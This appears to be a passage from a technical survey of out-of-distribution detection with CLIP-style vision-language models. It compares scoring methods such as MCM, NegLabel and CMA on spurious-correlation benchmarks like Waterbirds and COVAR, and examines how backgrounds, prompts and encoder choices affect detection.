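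Errors on this test are hard to interpret because a detector that accepts a wolf as a dog may have relied on the grass or on the animals' resemblance. The choice of animals probably also matters a great deal. Zohrabi and colleagues' method had an FPR95 of 70.1% on this test with a standard deviation of 12 points, while its standard deviation was less than one point on each of the other four tests.

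Spurious ImageNet contains real photographs of spurious features that are enough on their own to make classifiers predict an ImageNet class. The photographs show the feature without the object. For example, a picture of a bird feeder with no bird leads classifiers to predict "hummingbird". In less common cases, two classes share a feature but classifiers favour one of them, so they mistake a fountain for a fireboat because of its water jet.

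These are realistic failures, and some of the pictures have a clear foreground object. But nobody has set r or divided the ID images into majority and minority groups, so the test cannot measure how errors grow with the correlation. The images are also ones that ImageNet classifiers get wrong, so CLIP could do better on them partly because it makes mistakes on different images.

### One method with three different scores

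The results for CLIP on Waterbirds are less precise than they look. Zohrabi and colleagues took most of the figures below from the original papers without rerunning the methods. All of them are for CLIP-B/16, a medium-sized version of CLIP.

Maximum concept matching (MCM) scores an image by its highest softmax probability among the class names. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegLabel, which also compares the image with thousands of words unrelated to the known classes. CMA, from *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), adds neutral phrases instead. CoVer averages the score over corrupted copies of the image. A method by Dai and colleagues uses descriptions written by a language model. SPROD, Zohrabi and colleagues' own method, measures the distance to prototypes made from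 labelled images.

| Method | Paper that reported the result | Uses labelled birds | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Ming and colleagues, 2022 | No | 98.36% | 5.87% |
| MCM | Jiang and colleagues | No | 93.30% | 14.45% |
| MCM | *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* | No | 90.31% | 25.66% |
| NegLabel | Jiang and colleagues | No | 94.67% | 9.5% |
| CoVer | *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* | No | 90.52% | 33.17% |
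| Descriptions from a language model | Dai and colleagues | No | 98.62% | 4.56% |
| CMA | *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* | No | 99.01% | 3.22% |
| SPROD | Zohrabi and colleagues | Yes | 99.01% | 2.94% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Ming and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | 99.55% | 2.21% |
| Maximum softmax probability after fine-tuning | Ming and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | 90.99% | 39.57% |

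MCM has three different published results with nominally the same model and data. Its AUROC varies by eight points across them, and its FPR95 is more than four times as high in one paper as in another.

The temperature τ can be ruled out as the cause, provided that all three papers used just two class names. Let s₁ and s₂ be the image's similarities to "waterbird" and "landbird". The MCM score is then

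$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-|s_1 - s_2|/\tau)}$$

This score rises with the difference |s₁ − s₂| at every temperature τ. For example, differences of 0.03 and 0.01 give scores of 0.5075 and 0.5025 at τ = 1, and 0.953 and 0.731 at τ = 0.01. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, which τ does not change, so both are the same at every temperature, apart from rounding.

A faulty implementation of MCM is also unlikely in the CoVer paper, *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* It reports an average AUROC of 90.76% and an FPR95 of 42.73% for MCM on the full ImageNet task with 1,000 classes, nearly the same as the original 90.77% and 42.74%. If the paper used the same code for Waterbirds, the difference there must come from how it set up that task.

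Zohrabi and colleagues suggest that the CoVer paper evaluated the task "over a different operating range". If they mean the choice of threshold, this does not explain the gap, because AUROC is calculated across all thresholds.

The remaining possible explanations are the wording of the prompts and the choice of ID and OOD images. Ming and colleagues used the prompt "this is a photo of a" followed by the class name. On ImageNet, with a larger version of CLIP, they lowered FPR95 from 38.17% to 35.23% by averaging five prompts. The gap on Waterbirds is much larger than that reduction, but wording could also matter more there, because the score depends on the difference between only two text vectors and "landbird" is an uncommon word.

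The mix of ID images could easily matter as much. AUROC over all ID images is the average of each group's AUROC, weighted by the group's share of the images. In an invented example, majority-group birds have an AUROC of 99% against the OOD images and minority-group birds have 90%. A test set with 90% majority-group birds gives 98.1%, and an evenly split one gives 94.5%, a difference of 3.6 points with the same model, prompts and OOD images. Changing the proportion of water scenes among the OOD images has a similar effect.

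It is unclear which of these explains the three figures, or whether the two lower figures have the same cause. To find out, someone would have to run one implementation of MCM on each paper's exact list of images and prompts.

For now, only comparisons within a paper are safe. Jiang and colleagues' 94.67% for NegLabel is lower than the original figure for MCM, but in their set-up NegLabel improved on MCM by 1.4 points of AUROC and about five points of FPR95. In CoVer's own paper, its AUROC was 0.2 points better than MCM's, but its FPR95 was 7.5 points worse.

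Zohrabi and colleagues give CMA's AUROC as 98.62% in their main text and 99.01% in their supplementary table. The table lists 98.62% as the result of Dai and colleagues, two rows above CMA, so they probably copied the number in the text from the wrong row. CMA's own results table would confirm this. If 99.01% is right, SPROD only ties with CMA on AUROC, although the text claims that SPROD outperforms it. SPROD's lead in FPR95 is 0.28 points, far smaller than the differences between papers for a single method.

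The best result comes from a 2022 paper that used Mahalanobis distance on CLIP's image vectors. Zohrabi and colleagues include MCM from that paper in their table but leave out the Mahalanobis result.

### What Waterbirds can still measure

Even an image classifier from before CLIP can nearly solve Waterbirds with the right scoring method. Zohrabi and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had never been trained on the task and scored each image by its distance to the most similar training images, which gave an AUROC of 98.6% and an FPR95 of 4.8%. SPROD reached an AUROC of 98.8% with the same encoder and 99.01% with CLIP. A difference of 0.2 points is almost no evidence of which encoder is better at separating birds from other things.

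Using CLIP's image vectors, SPROD also came close to its full performance with only a few labelled images in each minority group.

Waterbirds is no longer much use for ranking the strongest methods, but it can still identify a weak detection score. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 62.3% on the same frozen ResNet-50, clearly below nearest-neighbour distance. Waterbirds can also show whether fine-tuning damages a detector that worked well before.

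A good result on Waterbirds also doesn't show whether a detector would reject the boat. A detector that had only learned to check for some object in front of the background would reject an empty lake but accept a boat. On the other hand, the boat might be easier for CLIP to reject than the empty lake, because its image vector would move towards "boat" and away from both kinds of bird.

Methods can rank differently on a test with new objects. Ming and colleagues also tested CLIP with ten ImageNet classes as ID and 20 closely related classes as OOD, with pairs such as dogs and wolves or container ships and sailboats. They did not build in a spurious correlation. Mahalanobis distance, the best method on Waterbirds, had an FPR95 of 78.32%, while MCM had 5.00%. When they swapped the two sets, the figures were 43.03% and 12.91%. CLIP's image vectors contain enough information to reject an empty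 lake, but in this test Mahalanobis distance was a poor guide to whether an object belonged to a known class.

Two larger tests, ImageNet-X and ImageNet-OOD, are better suited than Waterbirds to measuring whether a detector recognises a new kind of object. ImageNet-X uses unknown classes that are close in meaning to the known ones. ImageNet-OOD keeps covariate shift small, so a detector can rely less on differences in style or image source.

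However, neither test fixes the correlation rate between objects and backgrounds. Their photographs may well contain such correlations, but because these are uncontrolled, an error cannot be traced to the background. A direct test of the boat, which none of the five spurious-OOD tests provides, would paste boats and other new objects onto the Waterbirds scenes and vary r in the training images while keeping everything else the same.

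## Scoring an image against class names

A contrastive vision-language model can score an image using only a list of class names. The basic method is maximum concept matching (MCM), from the 2022 paper on CLIP by Ming and colleagues. It treats the text vector of each class name as a prototype and measures how clearly the image matches one name better than the rest. This is a problem for the boat on the lake, which can match "waterbird" better than "landbird" without matching either well.

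### How maximum concept matching works

MCM follows CLIP's zero-shot classification up to the class probabilities and then takes the largest one as its score. On the bird task the prompts are "this is a photo of a waterbird" and "this is a photo of a landbird". With K class names, cosines s₁ to s_K and temperature τ, the score is

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_{i} \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

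Ming and colleagues set τ to 1 in most of their experiments. Cosines differ by a few hundredths, so at this temperature every score stays close to 1/K. This doesn't harm detection, which depends only on the order of the scores.

Here are invented cosines for a duck and a boat on the same lake:

| Image | Cosine to "waterbird" | Cosine to "landbird" | Difference | Score at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
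| Duck on a lake | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.515 |
| Boat on a lake | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.515 |

The boat's cosine with each class name is 0.08 lower than the duck's, but the softmax cancels any offset shared by all the cosines. With two classes, the score depends only on the difference between the cosines, so the two images get the same score at any temperature, and no threshold can accept the duck and flag the boat.

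The boat has no beak or feathers that could favour "waterbird". The lake can account for the whole 0.06 if the text vector for "waterbird" is closer to pictures of water than the text vector for "landbird" is.

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, proved the general version of this. Adding the same amount to every cosine leaves the MCM score unchanged, whatever the number of classes. They also showed that when τ is much larger than the spread of the cosines,

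$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K\tau}\left(\max_i s_i - \text{mean}_i\, s_i\right)$$

For the duck, this gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.28 − 0.25) = 0.515. They call the largest cosine the "level" of the match, and its lead over the average the "sharpness". MCM keeps the sharpness and discards the level, although in the example only the level distinguishes the duck (0.28) from the boat (0.20).

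### Why use a softmax at all

Ming and colleagues argue for applying a softmax to CLIP's cosines, although using the largest cosine as the score would be simpler. The largest cosines of ID and OOD images overlap heavily, especially when there are many classes. But an OOD image tends to have nearly equal cosines to all the class names, while an ID image has one that stands out from the average, and softmax magnifies this difference.

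Ming and colleagues expect softmax to help OOD detection with models like CLIP but to hurt it with ordinary classifiers. An ordinary classifier's training already pushes the logit of the right class far above the others, and applying softmax can make the classifier overconfident about OOD images.

They back this up with a theorem. It assumes that for every OOD image, the second-highest cosine exceeds the remaining ones by less than some small δ on average. Then softmax accepts no more OOD images than the largest cosine would, provided that τ is above

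$$T = \frac{\lambda (K-1)(\lambda^{\text{wo}} + \delta - s_{2})}{K\lambda - 1}$$

where λ is the threshold with softmax, λ^wo the threshold without it, and s₂ the second-highest cosine. For 100 ImageNet classes against photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, they estimated λ = 0.011, λ^wo = 0.26, δ = 0.03 and s₂ = 0.23. This gives T = 0.65, below the τ of 1 that they used.

That check is fragile, because the denominator is a small difference. If λ were 0.0106, which also rounds to 0.011, T would be about 1.05 and the guarantee would not apply. The measured errors are better evidence. These are FPR95 figures for CLIP-B/16, averaged over four ordinary OOD test sets without a controlled spurious correlation:

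| Known classes | Largest cosine | MCM |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford-Cars | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| Oxford-Pet | 0.14% | 1.70% |
| Food-101 | 2.37% | 1.86% |
| ImageNet-10 | 2.22% | 0.33% |
| ImageNet-20 | 13.93% | 2.60% |
| ImageNet-1k | 69.08% | 42.74% |

Softmax helps a great deal on ImageNet and hardly matters, or does slight harm, on the narrow collections of cars, pets and food.

The theorem's assumption holds trivially in the bird task, which has only two classes. The second-highest cosine is also the lowest, so there are no others for it to exceed. The boat therefore satisfies the assumption but still gets the same score as the duck.

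De la Jara and colleagues found a case where discarding the level of the cosines made detection much worse. On CUB-200, which supplies the birds in Waterbirds, MCM had an FPR95 of 23%, against 2% for the largest cosine. They ran seven detectors on 17 collections of known classes, and each had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one collection. So a good average on ImageNet is a weak reason to trust a score on another task.

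Their remedy checks the level and the sharpness separately. It converts the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among a sample of ID images and uses the lowest of the three. If only 1% of birds match their best name as weakly as the boat does, the boat scores at most 0.01 and the detector flags it, however typical its sharpness. This lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. Unlike MCM, the method needs a sample of bird photographs. A duck in a wood that matches its name weakly would also get a low percentile.

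### Adding names outside the known classes

NegLabel, the method of Jiang and colleagues, gives the image something else to match. It compares the image with the known class names and also with thousands of "negative labels", words unrelated to those classes. Its score is the share of the total that goes to the K known names rather than the M negative ones:

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(s_i/\tau) + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(\tilde{s}_j/\tau)}$$

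Here the s̃_j are the image's cosine similarities to the negative labels. The numerator sums the terms for all the known names instead of using only the best match, so an image's score does not drop when CLIP matches it about equally well to two similar dog breeds.

In the bird example, a single negative label, "boat", breaks the tie at τ = 0.01:

| Image | "waterbird" | "landbird" | "boat" | NegLabel score |
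|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.9997 |
| Boat on a lake | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.0001 |

The lake still makes "waterbird" score higher than "landbird" in both rows, but this no longer matters because the boat now has its own name, which scores higher than both.

In practice, nobody knows in advance that an image will show a boat, so Jiang and colleagues collect words in bulk. They start from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database, and measure how far each word's text vector is from those of the class names. They use the 5th percentile of each word's distances rather than the smallest, so that a useful word isn't excluded for being close to one odd class name. They keep the 10,000 most distant words.

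They use a simplified model to explain why so many negative labels are needed. Suppose an ID image matches each negative label with probability p₁ and an OOD image with a higher probability p₂, independently for each label. If p₁ is 1% and p₂ is 2%, the expected numbers of matches with 100 labels are 1 and 2, so an ID image can easily match more labels than an OOD image by chance. With 10,000 labels, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so the two distributions hardly overlap.

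Independence is a strong assumption, since a picture that matches "ship" probably matches "ferry" too. A second assumption is that p₂ is higher than p₁, which is only partly true for a spurious OOD image. The boat and the duck both appear on a lake, so their images match "shore" and "ripple" about equally often, and only the words for the object can separate them.

#### When no negative label fits

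Suppose "teapot" replaces "boat" in the list and has a cosine of 0.12 with both images. The boat image then scores 0.9997, and the duck image scores even closer to 1. Their order is still right, but an image of a duck in a wood with a highest cosine of 0.19 would score 0.9991, below the boat image.

Adding many words helps even when none of them describes the boat. With 10,000 words at a cosine of 0.12 to both images, the duck scores 0.999 and the boat 0.23. The words provide a fixed baseline, so the boat's weaker match to "waterbird" lowers its score. This only works if the boat matches unrelated words as well as the duck does. If all the boat's cosines were 0.08 lower than the duck's, including those to the 10,000 words, the two images would tie again.

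#### When a negative label names the background

A word such as "lake" counteracts the shortcut because water then raises both the known and the unknown terms in the fraction. If "lake" has a cosine of 0.26 to both images, the boat's score drops to 0.0025 and the duck's to 0.88. But a small duck on a wide lake, with cosines of 0.24 to "waterbird", 0.18 to "landbird" and 0.29 to "lake", scores 0.007, almost as low as the boat, so the detector now makes its mistakes on waterbirds in their usual setting.

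If pre-training placed "lake" close to "waterbird", the selection rule may well drop "lake" from the list for being too similar to a known class. The correlation that makes the background misleading could therefore also remove the word that would have identified that background.

Jiang and colleagues limit the effect of badly chosen words by dividing the negative labels into groups, computing a score for each group and averaging the results. With 100 groups, one badly chosen word can lower a duck's score by at most 0.01. Averaging also limits the effect of useful words. If "boat" is the only negative label that fits the boat, and the other groups' scores don't distinguish the boat from a bird, the boat's score also falls by only 0.01. NegLabel therefore needs several fitting words, such as "ship", "canoe" and "ferry", spread over many groups.

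### Neutral phrases and better word lists

One way to avoid searching for the right word is to add phrases that describe nothing in particular. *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* calls these phrases agents and its method CMA. The idea comes from the paper's observation that, in CLIP, an image that fits none of the class names tends to match a long sentence that mentions no tangible object, while a picture of a cat still matches "cat".

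CMA uses as many neutral phrases as there are known classes and puts them only in the denominator:

$$S_{\text{CMA}}(x) = \frac{\max_{1 \le i \le K} \exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{2K} \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

Suppose two neutral phrases each have a cosine similarity of 0.22 to both the duck image and the boat image. At τ = 0.01, the duck scores 0.99 and the boat 0.06. Like the unrelated words, the phrases provide a baseline for judging how strong a match is, without anyone having to anticipate boats.

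The paper also reports that CLIP gives longer sentences higher scores, and that words for visible attributes such as "white" strongly affect the match. Both effects can cause errors. A neutral phrase that matches images only because it is long would also match ducks. A user who describes a class more fully, as "a waterbird on a lake", adds the spurious feature to the prototype.

Other work tries to correct the word list itself. Nobody has labelled which WordNet words fall outside the known classes, and a rule that selects words by distance can keep some that match ID images. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats this as a sampling bias and corrects for it. The general approach comes from learning with positive and unlabelled examples, and treats the pool as a mixture of words that belong with the known classes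 and words that don't. The share that belongs can be discounted if one can estimate how large it is and what its words look like.

The gain is modest. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR95 on ImageNet-1k of 22.33% for DNM, which seems to be this method, against 25.40% for NegLabel.

Coverage is probably the larger problem. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a test set built from ImageNet's own validation images, compares several ways of finding negative labels. Negative labels from WordNet lowered FPR95 by 3.2 points on average compared with the best score that used no negative labels, and those proposed by a GPT model lowered it by 19.2 points. But the best list a user could actually have drawn up still gave an FPR95 of 58.6%, which was 45 points higher than with a list of the OOD classes' correct names. CLIP could tell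 most of these images apart when given the right words, but existing methods did not find those words.

De la Jara and colleagues found further evidence of this limit. For very different tasks, NegLabel's selection rule picked words that overlapped by about 90% with its list for ImageNet. NegLabel's FPR95 was 13.1 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points higher on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and 38.4 points higher on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Hu and colleagues instead report a lower FPR95 for NegLabel than for MCM on CIFAR-100, with both easy and hard OOD images. The two papers may have used different OOD images, so it is uncertain which method does better on CIFAR-100.

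### What the class names contribute

Lee and colleagues set out in 2025 to explain why these scores work. They analysed the score from the CMA paper, which three of them had co-written. They used the 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID and the usual four collections as OOD: iNaturalist, the scene datasets SUN and Places, and Textures. None of these tests controls a spurious correlation.

They describe three patterns. ID images are on average most similar to their own class name. ID images also match their closest class name better than OOD images match theirs. The two groups separate better when the score also takes OOD phrases into account.

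For the first of these, Lee and colleagues give an average cosine similarity of 0.51 to the correct name and 0.22 to the best wrong one. They describe the 0.51 as "based on typical CLIP scores", so it may not be a direct measurement. Jiang and colleagues put matching pairs in CLIP at about 0.3 and mismatched pairs at about 0.1. The direction of the gap is therefore safer to rely on than its size.

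To find out what language adds, they compared CLIP with image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The best combination in each group, by average AUROC, was:

| Model and score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 with class names and OOD phrases | 92.62% | 32.87% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, same score | 91.58% | 36.33% |
| ResNet-50 classifier, largest logit | 87.81% | 52.60% |
| ViT-B/16 classifier, maximum softmax probability | 83.34% | 61.63% |

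CLIP's lead is large on average but not universal, contrary to the paper's claim. On Textures, the ResNet-50 classifier with ODIN had an FPR95 of 47.00%, slightly below the 47.38% of CLIP-B/16.

The comparison cannot show that the class names are responsible for the advantage, because the image encoders also differ. CLIP was trained on far more images than the classifiers, which were trained on 1.28 million photographs. The paper's formal statement of the advantage doesn't show this either, because it requires only that a vision-language detector be at least as good as the worse of an image-only detector and a text-only one. Almost any method meets that standard, since a text-only detector doesn't use the image and is therefore useless.

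Ming and colleagues ran a fairer test in 2022 by keeping CLIP's image encoder and changing only the score. On ImageNet-1k, MCM had an AUROC of 90.77%, while Mahalanobis distance on CLIP's image vectors had only 73.14%. However, the energy score on a linear layer trained on those same vectors reached 92.26% and also had a lower FPR95 than MCM. Class names are therefore a convenient substitute for labelled images, but much of the detection performance seems to come from the image vectors.

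#### Wording and noise

Researchers phrase the prompt differently. Ming and colleagues put "this is a photo of a" before the class name, Hu and colleagues follow NegLabel and put "The nice" before it, and CMA uses the class name alone.

Lee and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They reworded the ID prompts using synonyms, paraphrases and different sentence structures, and left the OOD phrases unchanged. For each new set of prompts, they recorded how far the text vectors had moved and how much the AUROC had changed. Larger moves tended to go with lower AUROC (correlation about −0.42). Assuming a linear relationship, distance accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in AUROC (0.42² ≈ 0.18), so it would be a poor predictor of whether a particular rewording will lower AUROC.

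The paper calls these detectors vulnerable to disturbances in the text, including malicious ones. The supporting experiments varied the length and vocabulary of the OOD phrases, and performance rose or fell depending on the test set. They did not include typing errors or deliberate attacks, so the claim about attacks is a conjecture.

Their clearest warning is against adding broad category names to the OOD phrases. When the known classes were breeds of pet, adding "a photo of a pet" made detection much worse. The same happened with dishes of food, breeds of dog and the bird species of CUB-200, because every ID image also matches the broader name. On the bird task, an automatic method that added "bird" or "animal" to its negative labels would lower the scores of the images it should accept.

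Image noise did less damage. Lee and colleagues added several kinds of noise and blur to both ID and OOD images at increasing strength. In their plots, most left the AUROC nearly unchanged, and only salt-and-pepper noise lowered it noticeably. This result is useful for images from a poor camera, but it has little bearing on spurious correlations, because noise leaves the usual background in place, such as the lake around a duck, and the trouble comes when that background is removed.

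### Are text vectors in the wrong place?

All these methods use text vectors as prototypes for images, which Hu and colleagues argue is a mistake in principle. Earlier studies had found that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation known as the modality gap.

Their argument starts from the prototypes one would choose with labelled images at hand, namely those that minimise the classification loss on them. Theorem 1 gives the form of each one:

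$$w_k^* \propto \sum_{i \in \text{class } k} (1 - \pi_{ik})\, z_i \;-\; \sum_{i \notin \text{class } k} \pi_{ik}\, z_i$$

where z_i is the vector of image i and π_ik the probability that the image gets for class k. The best prototype is a weighted sum of image vectors, with positive weights for the class's own images and negative weights for the others. It therefore lies in the span of the image vectors, the set of everything that one can build by adding multiples of them. A text vector need not lie there.

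Theorem 2 turns this into a minimum distance. If r_k is the text vector of class k, with length one, and P r_k is the part of it inside the span, then

$$\sum_k \lVert r_k - w_k^* \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \sum_k 2\,(1 - \lVert P r_k \rVert)$$

For example, if the part inside has a length of 0.8, the squared distance is at least 0.4. Hu and colleagues conclude that better prompts or better negative labels cannot close the gap.

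The theorem seems weaker than this conclusion. CLIP-B/16 vectors have 512 dimensions, and a few thousand photographs will normally span all of them. Every text vector then lies inside the span, and the guaranteed distance is zero. If a text vector does have a part outside the span, that part is at right angles to every image vector in the span, so it adds nothing to the match and only scales down all the cosines for that class by a common factor. This can bias the comparison if the cosines for "waterbird" shrink more than those for "landbird", but a text vector that points the wrong way inside the span would do more harm, and the theorem puts no lower limit on that error in direction.

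The practical results are stronger than the theory. The proposed method starts from the text vectors of the class names and negative labels, and moves them as unlabelled test images arrive. An image with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 adjusts the prototypes of the known classes, one with a score of at most 0.05 adjusts those of the unknown ones, and the rest change nothing. These are the results on ImageNet-1k with CLIP-B/16, again without a controlled spurious correlation:

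| Method | Learns from test images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | No | 90.82% | 43.93% |
| NegLabel | No | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| DNM | No | 94.52% | 22.33% |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel | Yes | 96.66% | 18.92% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | Yes | 97.75% | 12.79% |

Part of the improvement over NegLabel must come from adapting to the OOD images during the test. AdaNeg, an earlier method, also does this, so it is the better comparison. The new method's FPR95 is about six points lower than AdaNeg's. When the OOD classes resembled the known ones, the new method still accepted 52.86% of the OOD images as known, compared with 69.45% for NegLabel.

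The updates reinforce the first score whether it is right or wrong, so a spurious correlation could make them harmful. If no negative label fits the boat and it scores 0.9997, the method counts it as a known object and moves the "waterbird" prototype towards boats on lakes. The next boat then scores even higher. If "boat" is among the negative labels, the same rule works as intended.

It is also doubtful that the prototypes in Theorem 1 are the right target on such data, because they are optimal for the labelled images. If 90% of the waterbirds in those images are on water, prototypes that use the water will classify those images better. It may even help if "waterbird" lies some distance from that optimum.

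### Whether zero-shot detectors escape spurious correlations

Ming and colleagues attribute CLIP's results on Waterbirds to MCM's use of no training photographs. They argue that MCM therefore avoids the problem with fine-tuning, which exposes a model to spurious correlations in the photographs.

This is right about the scores, which stay the same whatever the correlation rate among the bird photographs.

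The threshold, however, depends on the sample of birds used to set it. If 90% of the sample are majority-group birds, a threshold that accepts 95% of the sample could reject half of the minority group, compared with at most a tenth in a balanced sample. The methods that take percentiles from ID images or learn from test images depend on such a sample even more.

The argument does not cover associations between water and waterbirds that CLIP learned in pre-training, and negative labels don't remove them. CLIP presumably also learned the word "boat" from pictures with water in them, so a lake may raise an image's match to "boat" even when the object is a duck.

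MCM flags most of the birdless scenes in the Waterbirds test, so water alone seldom gives "waterbird" as clear a lead as a real bird does. Water could still give it a smaller lead, enough for an image of a boat on water to score higher than one of a duck in a forest.

The class names could also contribute to the association, since "waterbird" contains "water" and "landbird" contains "land". A text encoder might associate "waterbird" with lakes even if ducks appeared equally often on lakes and in car parks in web images. To separate the effect of the names from that of the web data, one could paste the same boat onto a lake and into a field and compare its cosines, once with "waterbird" and "landbird" and once with species names such as "mallard" and "sparrow". If the lake still raised the boat's score for "mallard" relative to "sparrow", the word "water" in the class name could not be the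 reason.

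## How architecture and pre-training recipe change detection

The encoder determines how much of an image's vector describes the object, such as a duck, rather than the background, such as a lake. Encoders differ in architecture, size, training data and training objective, and most published comparisons change several of these at once. Most of the evidence on vision-language models comes either from ordinary OOD tests, which don't control the correlation between objects and backgrounds, or from classification, where every object belongs to a known class.

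### Background associations in CLIP

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test set of photographs of 45 kinds of animals, split into easy and hard sets according to CLIP's accuracy. The hard set should show animals on unusual backgrounds, so lower accuracy there would suggest that CLIP relies on the usual backgrounds.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) disputed this reading in *Concept Regions Matter*. The easy and hard photographs also differ in viewpoint, pose and the size of the animal, any of which could lower accuracy. CLIP can also rely on the background and still give the correct label. In one photograph, it recognised a water ouzel, a bird that feeds in streams, by the water around it.

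They developed a method called CCI to find out which part of an image a label depends on. CLIP's image encoder divides an image into small square patches and computes a vector for each patch as well as for the whole image. CCI groups similar patches, such as those that show water. It then blocks the encoder's attention to one group at a time and measures how far the similarity between image and label drops. If s is the original similarity and s_k the similarity without group k, the weight of that group is

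$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

Suppose the ouzel photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to its label. The similarity falls to 0.24 without the water, 0.27 without the bird and 0.29 without the rocks. The drops are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, so the water has a weight of 60%, the bird 30% and the rocks 10%.

A second model outlines the animal. If a wrong label depends mainly on regions outside the outline, the error counts as background-driven. For the other errors, GPT-4o judges whether the right and wrong classes look alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang do. If they do, the error counts as a fine-grained confusion.

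On CounterAnimal, CLIP-B/16 mislabelled 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.23% of the errors on the easy set and 7.26% on the hard set, while fine-grained confusions made up 60.4% overall. (These must be shares of errors, not of all images, because 60.4% exceeds the error rate on either set.) The background therefore led to a wrong label on about 2.0% of the easy images and 3.4% of the hard ones. That 1.4-point difference is about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the two sets.

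However, CCI can miss errors that occur because a helpful background is absent. Suppose CLIP labels a duck in a wood as a grouse because nothing in the picture suggests water. The label "grouse" may depend mostly on the bird's body, so the error would count as a fine-grained confusion, even though a pond behind the bird would have prevented it. The low share of background-driven errors therefore shows that backgrounds seldom lead CLIP to the wrong label, but they may still often help it find the right one.

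Another experiment in the same paper supports this. Agarwal and colleagues built a new test set, COVAR, by taking 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and using an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, such as beaches and kitchens. CLIP-B/16's accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 points, with losses ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for a few. Yet only 15.6% of the errors on the new backgrounds were background-driven. Part of the drop may be due to the editing, since a generated swan can look less like a swan than the original, but missing background cues could explain much of the rest.

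### What COVAR shows about size, data and objective

COVAR also varies the viewpoint, size, position and orientation of each object, for a total of 396,000 images. Of these changes, shrinking the object affected reliance on the background the most. For CLIP-B/16, it raised the share of background-driven errors from 15.6% to 33.9%.

The table shows 12 of the benchmark's 18 versions of CLIP and SigLIP. "B", "L", "H" and "bigG" are model sizes in increasing order, "SO" is a size that SigLIP uses, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. The last two columns show the percentage of all images that each model mislabelled because of the background, which is its error rate multiplied by its share of background-driven errors.

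| Model | Training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, all images | The same, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% | 29.8% |
| CLIP B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% | 25.4% |
| CLIP L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% | 21.6% |
| CLIP B/32 | DataComp | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% | 38.4% |
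| CLIP B/16 | DataComp | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% | 22.2% |
| CLIP L/14 | DataComp | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% | 20.4% |
| CLIP L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% | 24.8% |
| CLIP H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% | 23.3% |
| CLIP bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% | 21.7% |
| SigLIP B/16 | WebLI | 57.5% | 16.5% | 7.0% | 23.8% |
| SigLIP 2 B/32 | WebLI | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3% | 34.0% |
| SigLIP 2 SO/14 | WebLI | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% | 26.7% |

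Model size makes little difference. The three LAION-2B models have the same patch size, image resolution and training data, and they mislabel 6.5% to 6.8% of images because of the background. With small objects, this error rate falls from 24.8% for the smallest model to 21.7% for the largest, so a larger model may help a little when the object is hard to see.

The evidence on training data is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that carefully selected data, such as DataComp, reduce reliance on the background. Among L/14 models at the same resolution, the DataComp model has a slightly lower share of background-driven errors than OpenAI's (15.7% against 17.1%). But among B/32 models, the DataComp model has the higher share (23.6% against 14.0%).

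Smaller patches help more consistently, at least with small objects. B/16 makes fewer background-driven errors on them than B/32 in both the OpenAI and DataComp families. A patch 32 pixels wide can contain a whole small bird and the water around it, which may make the two harder to separate.

It's unclear whether SigLIP's sigmoid loss matters. The original SigLIP at B/16 has a similar share of background-driven errors to the two CLIP models of the same size, while both SigLIP 2 models in the table have clearly higher shares than the original. All three SigLIP models were trained on WebLI, which none of the CLIP models used, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

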